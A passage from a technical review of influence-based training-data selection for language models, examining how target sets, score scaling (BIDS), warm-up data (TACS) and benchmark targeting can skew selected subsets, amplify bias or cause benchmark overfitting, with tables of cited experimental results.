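The clearest measurement of a selected subset concentrating on a few groups comes from small image models. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes an experiment that selected training subsets from 5,000 images of handwritten digits, drawn at random from a standard dataset in which each digit is about equally common. The measure of evenness was entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each digit's share of the subset. Entropy is highest when all ten shares are equal. When the subsets were small, selection by ordinary influence scores produced images of only a few digits, and networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on random subsets. Adding a term that lowers an image's score when it resembles images already chosen made the subsets as even as random ones.

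In the same comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and instruction data, the average score over seven tasks was 57.3 without the term, 66.9 with it and 63.0 for random selection. A similar collapse may therefore occur in instruction tuning, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which kinds of example a subset lacks. The image experiment didn't use a deliberately skewed target set, so it supports the claim that top-score selection can amplify small differences, but not that such selection passes on a particular social bias.

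#### Changing the validation set in human-feedback data

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) changed the set that guides the influence scores, but studied reward models rather than instruction tuning. Reward models learn from people's choices between two responses, then score responses to help developers train a chatbot. People sometimes choose the longer response regardless of its quality. To imitate this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset and switched 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won.

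They then used influence functions to find the comparisons that most increased the loss on a validation set, which serves as the target set here. Their main validation set, Concise, had 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was helpful and short. In an alternative set, Verbose, the preferred response was helpful and long.

The measure of success was the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen switched comparison ranks as more harmful than a randomly chosen unswitched one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.80 with Concise and 0.202 with Verbose.

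A value that far below 0.5 means the ranking was nearly reversed. With Verbose as the validation set, influence functions scored most of the biased comparisons as more helpful than the unbiased ones. A developer who kept the highest-ranked data would have kept a disproportionate share of the biased comparisons, even though the training data was the same. With the two validation sets combined, the bias was still detectable, but less clearly than with Concise alone.

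This is good evidence for the mechanism, and in a separate test Min and colleagues found that 50 validation examples were enough to detect the bias. But the bias concerned length rather than a social group. The scores came from influence functions with second derivatives, not the gradient similarity that LESS uses, and the experiment used a reward model, which learns from comparisons instead of written answers. The experiment shows that a skewed target set can reverse which examples look useful, but it gives no estimate of how strongly a mostly male or mostly American target set, for example, would skew an instruction-tuning subset.

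#### Rare requests to a voice assistant

Anand, Tan and Minakova had already warned in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023) that influence-based filtering can remove less frequent language patterns and so increase bias in the trained model. At Amazon Alexa, they tested a score called the variance of gradients on models for a Japanese voice assistant. The score measures how much an example's gradients change during training. It doesn't use a target set, so their results can't show how a skewed target set affects the training set.

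An 11-day study with real users compared a system trained on all the historical data with one trained on about half of it, chosen mainly by this score. With the smaller set, the rate of requests that the assistant could not act on fell by 1.18%. A broader measure of likely failures showed no significant change overall, but it rose by 0.56% on the least common 40% of requests (95% confidence interval 0.003% to 1.09%).

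The effect is small and only just significant. The study had no comparison group whose system was trained on a random half of the data, so the loss may come from having less data rather than from how Anand and colleagues chose it. Rare requests are also not the same as dialects or minority groups, though a dialect with few speakers would face a similar risk.

#### The missing direct test

None of the experiments described so far varied the share of a demographic group, dialect, language or political view in an instruction-tuning target set and then counted what the method selected. LESS's multilingual test kept the shares of its nine languages equal. The warning by Yang and colleagues therefore remains an inference for social groups. The arithmetic and the human-feedback experiment make it plausible, but neither shows how large the effect is.

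### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test needs a pool in which the group is the only systematic difference between examples. For dialects, researchers could take 50,000 instructions and write each one in two dialects, with responses of similar length and quality. Each dialect would then have 50,000 examples, so selecting 5,000 examples could not exhaust either one.

The researchers would build target sets of equal size with 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of their examples in the first dialect. They would need many versions of each, with different questions, because small sets can differ by chance in subject or format. They would then run several selection rules on the same scores to separate the effect of the scores from that of the rule.

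The main result would be the dialect's share of the subset compared with its share of the target set. When shares are near 0% or 100%, odds make the comparison clearer. If the dialect made up 80% of the target set and 95% of the subset, its odds would have risen from 4 to 1 to 19 to 1, an increase of almost five times.

The experiment would also need several warm-up runs. Yang and colleagues ran LESS with six sets of warm-up data while keeping the pool, target set and scoring rule the same. The top 500 choices from any two runs overlapped by 7% to 67%, with a median of 42%. Models trained on the selected subsets scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on TyDiQA. A single run with a skewed target set could therefore differ a great deal from a single run with a balanced one for reasons unrelated to the skew.

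Counting examples is not enough, because a skewed subset may not produce a skewed model. The researchers would also have to train models on the subsets and compare the quality of their answers in each dialect. They should also train models on random subsets with the same dialect shares. If a model trained on a LESS subset with 95% of one dialect gave worse answers in the other dialect than a model trained on a random subset with the same share, the particular examples would matter as well as the proportions.

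A similar design would work for languages, although translations can differ in quality. Political views would be harder, because changing the position a response argues for would also change the rest of its content.

### Using the target set to reduce bias

A developer can also use the target set to remove a bias. If they know that B is rare in the pool, they can make half of the target examples B. In the illustration above, round-robin would then select 2,500 examples from each group even if A made up 90% of the pool, as long as the pool contained at least 2,500 B examples. Random selection from the same pool would pick only about 500 B examples.

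Balancing the target set works less well when its gradients are averaged. If groups A and B have equal shares, candidates from both score 0.71, and a small difference in the gradients can decide which group fills the subset. A developer who wants a balanced subset therefore needs a selection rule that preserves the target set's balance.

The most relevant evidence comes from Min and colleagues, who ranked the comparisons by their influence on Concise, switched the labels of the most harmful ones and retrained the reward model. The table shows how often the retrained model scored the preferred response higher in each validation set.

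| Training data | Concise | Verbose |
|---|---|---|
| With added length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 3.28% of labels switched back or changed | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| 6.56% switched back or changed | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% switched back or changed | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| Original data, before the bias was added | 58.5% | 41.8% |

When the researchers switched as many labels as they had originally tampered with, accuracy on both Concise and Verbose came within about a point of its level with the original data. When they switched 50% more labels than that, accuracy on Concise rose well above the original level and accuracy on Verbose fell further below it.

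The researchers suggest that the extra changes also removed length bias that was already in the public dataset. A survey partly supports this. People checked the 100 comparisons in the unmodified dataset that were ranked as most harmful using Concise, and judged 47 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. But they judged 38 of the flagged comparisons to be correctly labelled, so switching every flagged label would also introduce many errors. Part of the gain on Concise may be a new preference for short responses. The researchers also appear to have used Concise both to choose the changes and to grade the result, which favours the method.

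Concise was itself unbalanced, since it leaned against a bias that the researchers had added. It worked better for detecting that bias than the more even combination of Concise and Verbose. A target set that leans against a known bias may therefore correct it more effectively than a balanced one, but it can also overcorrect, and the developer has to know the direction of the bias beforehand.

The target set must also resemble the pool in other ways. When Min and colleagues used a validation set from a different dataset, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.62. If all the B examples in a target set came from one website or one annotator, the method might select for that source's style instead of for the group.

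Equal or proportional shares don't guarantee the best results. In tests on stored data, Anand and colleagues compared ways of removing 52% of a voice assistant's training examples. Random removal raised the error rate for identifying a request's topic by 6.0%, and keeping each topic's original share raised it by 5.2%. Sampling by the variance of gradients across the whole dataset changed those shares considerably but raised the error rate by only 2.9%. Some topics evidently need more examples than others, and the same may be true of languages and dialects.

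Developers who want to reduce bias in this way have few ready-made tools. *Aligning the Query Space* presents a selection method that already gives less weight to what the subset covers, but lists formal bias-aware algorithms as future work. If the pool lacks suitable examples for a group, no choice of target set helps, and the developer has to collect or write them.

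## Skews that the scoring adds when the target set is balanced

Even when a developer gives every task the same number of target examples, the selected subset can overrepresent some tasks. Influence scores are higher for some tasks than others, often for reasons unrelated to how much the model can learn, so a selection rule that compares raw scores across tasks favours the high-scoring ones. The choice of warm-up data also changes which examples rank highest. Inspecting only the target set would not reveal either problem.

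### Unequal scales between tasks

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest study of the first problem in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*. They used LESS to choose data for training a single model, Llama-3-8B, to do well on seven benchmarks, and took 50 target examples from each. The pool was UltraInteract, which has about 288,000 examples of reasoning in maths, coding and logic. They used the whole pool for the warm-up run, so the results did not depend on which warm-up examples were sampled.

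Average influence over the pool was highest for MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and lowest for BBH, which tests reasoning, the opposite of what one would expect from a pool that teaches reasoning. Averages also varied among target examples from the same benchmark. In IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, the highest and lowest averages were more than 0.0025 apart, even though no target example in any benchmark had an average above about 0.001.

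LESS ranks each pool example by its highest influence on any one task. At a 10% budget, more of the selected examples had their highest influence on MMLU than on any other benchmark. The table gives the resulting scores for LESS and for BIDS, the remedy that Dai and colleagues propose.

| Benchmark | Random 10% | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 47.8 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| MBPP (coding) | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.4 |
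| BBH (reasoning) | 65.0 | 62.0 | 65.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.9 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| GSM-Plus (maths) | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 |
| MATH (maths) | 24.0 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 17.8 | 19.3 | 23.4 |
| Average | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |

The extra attention to MMLU brought no gain there, probably because the pool contained little data that could help. Even training on all of UltraInteract for one epoch gave only 64.1. Yang and colleagues saw something similar with Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 56.2 on MMLU before instruction tuning and 55.7 on average after training on LESS subsets. An influence score depends on how closely two gradients align, which is a weak indicator of how much the model can improve.

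The half-point gap between LESS and random choice is weak evidence that either is better. LESS was ahead by that much at a 5% budget and behind by that much at 15%. Training runs are also noisy. When Su and colleagues retrained a model on the same 1,000 examples, its accuracy in maths moved by up to 8.9 points. It is safer to conclude that LESS had no clear advantage over random choice when selecting data for seven tasks at once.

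The differences in scale are mostly unexplained. Answer length accounts for part of them, even though LESS uses cosine similarity to limit the effect of length. Across six of the benchmarks, those with shorter answers had higher average influence (a correlation of −0.77). IFEval did not fit this pattern, and across individual target examples the correlation was only −0.08.

The problem also appears in models that handle images. *ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient scores to a pool of 665,000 instructions about pictures. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.00815 for one benchmark, MME, and 0.00126 for another, VQAv2. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve around the same average, an example three standard deviations above average for VQAv2 (about one in 740) would only tie with an example in the top third for MME. Selecting the highest raw scores would therefore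 fill the subset with examples that are mediocre for MME before reaching most of the best ones for VQAv2.

### How BIDS evens out the scores

BIDS (Balanced and Influential Data Selection) starts from a table with one row for each pool example and one column for each target example. It then works as follows:

1. In each column, subtract the column's average from every score and divide by the column's standard deviation. A score of 2 now means "two standard deviations better than the typical pool example" for every target example.
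2. Start with an empty subset.
3. For each target example, calculate the average standardised score of the examples selected so far.
4. For each remaining candidate, subtract these averages from its own scores and note the largest difference.
5. Add the candidate whose largest difference is highest, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The target set has one question about general knowledge and one about following a format. Across the pool, raw scores for the knowledge question have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. Those for the format question have an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer can select three of these five candidates:

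| Candidate | Raw, knowledge | Raw, format | Standardised, knowledge | Standardised, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 14 | −2 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Q | 12 | −1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| R | 8 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| T | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Taking the highest raw scores gives P, Q and R, all of which mainly help with knowledge. Standardising the scores first replaces R with S.

BIDS also begins with P, whose 3.0 is the highest standardised score. The subset's averages are then 3.0 for knowledge and −1.0 for format. Q's format score exceeds the format average by 1.0, T's by 2.8 and S's by 3.0, so BIDS adds S. The averages become 1.5 and 0.5. Q's knowledge score now exceeds the knowledge average by 1.0, and T's format score exceeds the format average by 1.3, so BIDS adds T.

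| Subset | Average for knowledge | Average for format |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R (highest raw scores) | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| P, Q, S (highest standardised scores) | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| P, S, T (BIDS) | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Dai and colleagues describe this as helping the most underrepresented task. The algorithm usually does so, but it picks the candidate with the largest gain on any single target example. A sixth candidate with standardised scores of 2.9 and 0 would have beaten T in the last step, with a gain of 1.4 on the question that the subset already served better.

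#### How much it helps

BIDS had the highest average of the methods tested at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%. With Mistral-7B it tied with LESS at 5% and led at the larger budgets. With Llama-3-8B at 10%, it beat LESS by 1.6 points. About 0.6 points came from scoring candidates on single target examples instead of task averages, another 0.6 from standardising, and 0.4 from adding examples one at a time.

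About two thirds of BIDS's average gain over random choice came from IFEval, whose results vary so much that Dai and colleagues report the median of three runs. On the other six benchmarks, BIDS averaged 49.8 and random choice 49.4.

The difference was larger with the pool from the original LESS experiments, tested on five of the benchmarks. BIDS averaged 44.4, random choice 38.4 and LESS 37.8. On BBH alone, BIDS scored 53.5 and LESS 24.3. Models trained on the LESS subset tended to write "Let's think step by step" and then stop, so most of the gap came from unfinished answers. An unbalanced subset can thus cause a specific failure that has little to do with what the model knows.

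### What standardising cannot fix

BIDS can only balance the columns it has. If no target example is in Swahili, no column records whether the subset helps with Swahili, and a subset without any Swahili can still look balanced. With a single target, standardising has no effect, because it never changes the order within a column. This applies to the maths-only target of Su and colleagues, which filled the subset with 1,000 maths problems. They also tried standardising by comparing each pool example only with others from the same source. The resulting model scored 61.5% on a 200-question maths test, against 10.0% for a model trained on a subset containing only maths problems.

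Standardising also relies on every column containing useful information. If the pool has nothing relevant to a target example, the scores in that example's column are mostly noise, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives that noise as much weight as the real differences in other columns. When Dai and colleagues standardised scores separately for each target example, more of the selected examples had an MMLU question as their best match, yet BIDS scored no higher on MMLU than random selection.

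BIDS can also let unusual target examples determine much of the selected subset. In the earlier illustration, where dialects A and B have perpendicular gradients, BIDS would alternate between the two for as long as the pool had both, whatever their shares of the target set. That protects a minority dialect. But if 49 target examples were ordinary and one was offensive, with gradients perpendicular in the same way, half of the subset would go to matches for the offensive one, compared with 2% under greedy round-robin. Real gradients overlap, so the effect would be weaker, but a developer who uses BIDS has more reason to read every target example.

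BIDS also does not penalise duplicates. If the pool in the worked example had held a second copy of S, the copy's gain in the last step would have been 1.5, and BIDS would have chosen it over T.

#### Ranks and votes

Other rules avoid comparing scores across tasks at all. Round-robin over tasks, which Ivison and colleagues use, depends only on the order within each task. Wu and colleagues propose voting. Each task votes for every pool example in its top 20%, and the examples with the most votes form the subset. They compared these rules by how much of the full pool's performance a 20% subset retained:

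| Selection rule | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.8% |
| Highest raw score on any task | 96.1% |
| Round-robin over tasks | 96.7% |
| Sum of standardised scores | 96.8% |
| Voting | 98.6% |

Round-robin did well on one unusual benchmark and worse on the rest, because it gave that benchmark as many turns as any other. Voting avoids this by favouring examples that help many tasks. At the 20% budget, an example needed about five votes to be selected. An example that helps only one task, such as answering questions in a rare language, would get one vote and be left out. Voting therefore suits a developer who wants the best average but is a poor choice for protecting a minority.

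#### Gradients that all look alike

Rescaling the columns does not fix a further problem. If all gradients share a few strong directions, different targets produce similar rankings, and the subset reflects what is common in the pool more than what the developer asked for. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this in *DeGMatch*, using long worked solutions to maths problems. Fifty directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among the gradients. When rankings were based only on those directions, the correct target could be identified from among five maths targets 56% of the time, compared with 71% for rankings based on everything else and 20% for guessing.

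Their method removes the shared directions before comparing gradients. It averaged 60.7 over eight maths benchmarks, against 57.0 for LESS and 55.0 for random choice. But choosing the longest solutions gave 58.7, and the method also filters the pool by topic and takes gradient size into account, so removing the shared directions explains only part of its lead. Ordinary instructions are much shorter than these solutions and may behave differently.

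### How warm-up data changes the ranking

When Yang and colleagues changed only the warm-up data in the experiment described earlier, two runs of LESS could share as little as 7% of their top 500 examples. Rankings of the whole pool also varied, with correlations between runs from 0.10 to 0.84.

Training on the full pool gave a TyDiQA score of 62.25. LESS ranged from about that score to almost five points lower, depending on the warm-up data. Some of that spread is probably noise from the final training runs. In the same paper's main experiments, LESS scores on TyDiQA had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.6 points across three repeated runs. But that noise cannot explain the low overlap between the selected subsets, because selection happens before the final training.

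The ranking changes more when the warm-up data is skewed. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to compare random warm-up sets with sets drawn from one part of the pool. The table shows how much of the top 5% two runs shared. Two selections made purely by chance would share 5%.

| Pool | Source of each skewed warm-up set | Target | Overlap, skewed sets | Overlap, random sets |
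|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | One cluster of similar examples | TyDiQA | 24% | 65% |
| Four datasets | One dataset | TyDiQA | 21% | 51% |
| Four datasets | One dataset | MMLU | 11% | 41% |
| Four datasets | One dataset | BBH | 10% | 42% |

The selection also depends on when in training the gradients are computed. Su and colleagues compared checkpoints saved 40 training steps apart in a single warm-up run of Qwen3-4B. Early in the run, replacing the pool's older gradients with newer ones changed about 37% of the examples in the top-scoring tenth of the pool.

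The same balanced target set might therefore yield a balanced subset after one warm-up run and a skewed one after another. Nobody has yet measured how much the shares of languages, dialects or social groups vary between runs.

### Warming up on the target set

TACS, the successor to LESS from Yang and colleagues, avoids this dependence by doing its warm-up on the target set. It uses a version of LoRA so small that the model has little capacity to memorise the examples. It then measures the loss on every pool example twice, once after the first pass over the target set and once at the end. The score is the relative fall:

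score = (loss after first pass − loss at end) / loss after first pass

An example whose loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4 scores 0.2, and one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 scores 0.1. The score excludes the first pass because much of what the model learns then may be superficial, such as the format of the answers.

The length of the warm-up has to suit the task. To choose it, Yang and colleagues train the model on two thirds of the target set, then compare its gradient on that portion with its gradients on the remaining third and on 100 unrelated instructions. The gradient should be similar to the one on the remaining third but not to the one on the unrelated instructions. Using this procedure, they chose two passes for MMLU and BBH and 64 for TyDiQA.

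In 12 comparisons with LESS, covering four pools and three benchmarks, TACS was clearly better in five, clearly worse in one, and not clearly different in six. Selection with TACS also took 69% less computing time. But on MMLU and BBH, the TACS average was no better than the model's score before instruction tuning, so the useful evidence comes mainly from TyDiQA, where TACS averaged 60.9 and LESS 59.7.

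#### Does TACS inherit more of the target set's faults?

LESS and TACS both compare pool examples with the target set. The model states at which they make the comparison depend on the pool in LESS and on the target set in TACS. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the target set leaves out part of the task, pool examples for that part may score too low. They also note that nine examples are very few for choosing the length of the warm-up, since each check uses only three.

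TACS also lacks the protection that separate subtasks provide in LESS. It trains on all the target examples together and gives each pool example one score, which makes it easier for the majority to dominate. Yang and colleagues tried a grouped version on images of cats and dogs, with a separate warm-up for each class. It distinguished the classes better when the labels were correct but was slightly less resistant to wrong labels. They did not use it for instruction tuning.

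Another of their tests gives indirect evidence. They shifted the final warm-up state by set amounts and checked how the ranking of 1,500 Dolly examples changed. Shifts along the target set's gradient changed the ranking much more than shifts of the same size in random directions. A consistent fault in the target set, such as a preference for one dialect, might push the model in such a direction, while scattered errors would partly cancel out.

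The paper's test of faulty data doesn't show whether TACS inherits more faults from the target set than LESS does, because all the faults were in the pool. Yang and colleagues gave 40% of the pool images wrong labels and kept the 100 target images correct. TACS lost less accuracy than the gradient methods, which shows that a clean target set can protect against a bad pool. The missing experiment would run both TACS and LESS with a clean pool and a target set that has errors or a known skew. If TACS did inherit more of the faults, the damage could also spread further, because developers can reuse one target warm-up to score any number of pools.

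## Overfitting to narrow benchmarks

In most experiments on targeted selection, the target set consists of sample questions from the benchmark later used to grade the model. The method then favours pool examples that resemble the benchmark not only in the skill it tests but also in answer length, question format and subject. The score may rise because the model has learned to answer this particular test, while people who use the model notice little improvement.

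### How a benchmark's format enters the training data

Nayak and colleagues' study of targeted selection used five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and Codex (a set of programming tasks).

| Benchmark | Target examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 81 | 6,511 |
| Codex | 16 | 148 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 1,319 |
| TyDiQA | 9 | 5,077 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70 | 12,032 |

For BBH, GSM8K and TyDiQA, the target examples also appear in the test prompts to show the model how to answer. In the GSM8K experiment, the same eight worked solutions guide the choice of training data and appear before each test question, so their style affects the result through both the selected data and the prompt.

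Answer style can greatly affect a score. TyDiQA uses F1, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "1947" and the model writes "It happened in 1947", only one of its four words matches, so a correct answer gets an F1 of 0.4 out of 1. Training on examples with terse answers would raise that score without improving the model's reading or knowledge. Gradient-based selection favours short examples, as described earlier. At a budget of 10,000, the subsets that Nayak and colleagues chose with LESS gradients had shorter texts on all five benchmarks than those they chose with two other similarity measures.

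A developer building a tool that only answers questions about documents may accept a model that has become worse at maths. Specialisation becomes overfitting when the benchmark score rises more than the skill it is meant to measure, or when the model loses abilities that its users still need.

### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Overfitting to a benchmark's form also differs from leakage, in which test questions get into the training data. Developers look for leaks by comparing the training data with the test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items that used exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. Exact matching alone misses paraphrased questions, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out. Even a thorough search can't rule out this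 kind of overfitting, since a training example can copy a test's format without containing any of its questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this second practice "training on the test task". They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons between models. They tested 56 models that had not been instruction-tuned. Among models trained with the same compute, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

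The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. As a check, the researchers trained some copies of the older models on practice material and left other copies without it, which produced similar gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points. Training both groups further on practice material closed those gaps too. Much of the apparent progress on these benchmarks therefore came from practice, and targeted selection is an efficient way to find practice material.

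### What targeting one benchmark costs on others

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) measures this trade-off in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. Its method, BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), keeps the web text most similar to sample questions from chosen benchmarks. BETR compares texts by meaning rather than by gradients, so it isn't an influence method, but its target set plays the same role as in one. The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models. HellaSwag tests common sense and TriviaQA tests factual recall.

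| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

The model trained on text chosen for HellaSwag did best on HellaSwag but scored barely above the 25 expected from guessing on MMLU. Training on unfiltered web text gave an average score of 56.0, and for five of the ten benchmarks, choosing text for that benchmark alone gave a lower average.

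Targeting all ten benchmarks avoids these losses within the group, but the model can still do worse on benchmarks outside it. In a longer training run, the Apple researchers also tested models on 39 other benchmarks. Compared with a general quality filter, targeting the ten raised the average on those ten from 64.8 to 66.5 but lowered the average on the other 39 from 46.3 to 44.2. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

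Leakage of test questions doesn't explain the gains. Targeting the benchmarks' training questions gave an average score of 62.3, compared with 62.4 for targeting the test questions themselves. Removing web text that overlapped with the test questions lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

When the researchers targeted some of the 39 benchmarks and tested on the original ten, going from one target benchmark to five brought no improvement, but adding more did. The same may be true of instruction tuning, although its target sets are much smaller than BETR's, which had more than 14,000 examples for the ten benchmarks.

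### Lower loss without better answers

Nayak and colleagues provide the closest evidence on instruction tuning. Earlier comparisons had changed the similarity measure and the selection rule at the same time, so it was unclear which accounted for the results. Nayak and colleagues varied them separately. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples from Tulu V2, a pool of about 198,000, and used them to train Llama-2-7B.

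They first used greedy round-robin selection throughout and compared three measures of similarity: LESS gradients, the hidden states used by RDS+, and embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) from a separate, smaller model. Gradients gave the lowest target-set loss on all five benchmarks. They also gave the best scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, but RDS+ did better on GSM8K. Random subsets usually did worse than targeted ones at small budgets but often caught up at larger ones.

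The researchers measured that loss on the same eight or nine examples that had guided the selection. A low loss therefore confirms that the method worked as designed, but with so few examples it is weak evidence about the wider skill.

They then kept the gradients and varied the selection rule. Round-robin tended to score best at small budgets and optimal transport at larger ones. The rule that ranks each pool example by its highest similarity to any target example did worse than the others on three of the five benchmarks. BETR, by contrast, worked better with a maximum than with an average (62.2 against 58.2). This may be because BETR first converts similarities to ranks, so no target example can dominate just because its similarities are generally high.

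Closeness to the target set also matters less once the examples are fairly close. Nayak and colleagues divided the closest tenth of the pool into ten bands by distance and trained a model on examples from each. The target loss still rose steadily with distance, but the benchmark scores were similar. Many different subsets can therefore perform about equally well, so a developer could probably drop some doubtful examples without lowering the scores much.

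The results were less consistent with four newer models and a second pool, Dolci Instruct. Gradient similarity still predicted the target loss, but with SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B it predicted scores on BBH and Codex less well. With Dolci Instruct, RDS+ and embeddings often matched or beat gradients on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, while gradients still did better on TyDiQA. No selection rule was consistently best, so a developer can't assume that a method that wins on one pool will win on another. Random selection was again competitive at larger budgets.

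### The mismatch that selection cannot reduce

The upper bound that Nayak and colleagues prove, introduced earlier, helps explain why a low target loss may not be enough. In words, it is:

loss on the test ≤ distance from subset to target set + distance from target set to test + training loss on the subset + sampling term + joint error

As explained earlier, a better selection rule can reduce the first distance but not the second. If the test consists of more questions from the same benchmark, the second distance is probably small. But developers care about the questions users will ask, and these may be quite different. In these experiments, for example, each TyDiQA question comes with a passage that contains the answer, while many users ask questions without supplying a passage.

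The training loss is high if the subset is noisy or contradictory, even when it closely resembles the target set. The joint error is high if no subset of the pool can train the model to do well on that subset, the target set and the test at once, for instance because the pool lacks examples of the necessary skills.

The sampling term reflects the risk that small collections are unrepresentative by chance. It is proportional to

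1/√B + 2/√M + 1/√T

where B, M and T are the numbers of selected examples, target examples and test questions. With 10,000 selected examples and the TyDiQA figures above, this comes to 0.010 + 0.667 + 0.014, so the nine target examples account for about 96% of it. Selecting more training data would hardly change the total, while 100 target examples would reduce the middle part to 0.2. Because of the proof's assumptions, mentioned earlier, these numbers are only a guide.

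A second theorem bounds how far the best possible subset can outperform a random one. Part of this bound shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d) as the budget B grows, where d is the number of dimensions in which the method compares examples. This fits the finding that random selection catches up, but it doesn't explain how quickly it does so. With the 8,192 dimensions of LESS, increasing the budget from 500 to 10,000 would shrink that part by only 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the data may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions, which would make that part shrink faster.

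### Comparison with no training at all

Papers on targeted selection often leave out the simplest comparison, the model before any instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues include it in their tests of TACS. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, and those for the trained models are averaged over four pools.

| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.22 | 42.00 | 48.61 |
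| Random subset | 55.72 | 48.07 | 47.40 |
| LESS subset | 55.69 | 59.69 | 47.55 |
| TACS subset | 56.08 | 60.89 | 47.85 |
| Whole pool | 54.42 | 51.97 | 47.34 |

On MMLU and BBH, every trained model averaged below the untrained one. Training on data selected by LESS lowered the score slightly, about as much as training on randomly selected data, so comparing only those two would miss the drop. However, instruction tuning has benefits that these benchmarks don't measure, such as making a model more likely to follow requests.

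LESS raised the TyDiQA score by almost 18 points, while random selection raised it by about 6. Yang and colleagues suggest that TyDiQA leaves more room for improvement. Part of the gain may also come from answer style. When the training data came from the OpenAssistant conversations, random subsets lowered the score to 32.8, while LESS subsets raised it to 55.6. TyDiQA rewards brief answers, so LESS may have helped partly by avoiding conversational replies. Regrading the answers to accept any response containing the correct phrase would show how much of the gain depends on style.

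Nayak and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3-4B scored higher on MMLU-Pro before they instruction-tuned it than after. They suggest that the pool may have had too little useful data, or that the benchmark may have accidentally leaked into the model's pretraining data.

### Effects on later training

Developers often train a model in several stages, and data that suits one stage may make the next harder. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) trained a model with about 8 billion parameters on general instructions, maths, code, reasoning and safety in turn, selecting 25% of the data at each stage. In the table, learning speed summarises the early learning curve on the next stage. Forgetting is the average fall from the model's best earlier scores, so lower is better. Robustness is the score on tests that differ from the training data.

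| Selection method | Current stage | Learning speed | Forgetting | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 |
| Long-horizon (LHAS) | 61.4 | 0.67 | 3.9 | 58.2 |

Gradient-based selection performed best on the current stage and worst on everything else, even compared with three other methods. The researchers attribute this to repetitive updates. A single direction accounted for 63% of the variation in updates under gradient-based selection, compared with 31% under random selection. Two updates can help the current task equally while one moves the model towards what a later task needs and the other moves it away, and a score based only on the current task doesn't distinguish between them.

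LHAS, the researchers' own method, favours examples that cover neglected skills or resemble a small sample of likely future tasks, and penalises those that repeat earlier examples. It scored one point lower on the current stage but did better later, though the sample of future tasks gives it information that the other methods lack.

Selecting more data didn't remove the problem. At a 50% budget, gradient-based selection still had a lower overall long-term score than random selection (0.55 against 0.63). The harm was greatest when the next stage differed most from the current one. Yang, Zeng and Yang accept narrow selection for a model that nobody will update again, or whose next task will be very similar.

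These results apply to LESS only by analogy, because the gradient-based method in the study has no separate target set. It favours examples with large gradients, or with gradients similar to those of the current batch. The results are also hard to check, because the paper doesn't name the model and describes some of the data loosely, as in "GSM8K or MathInstruct". The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the numbers need replication with a real target set.

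### Tests for a narrow fit

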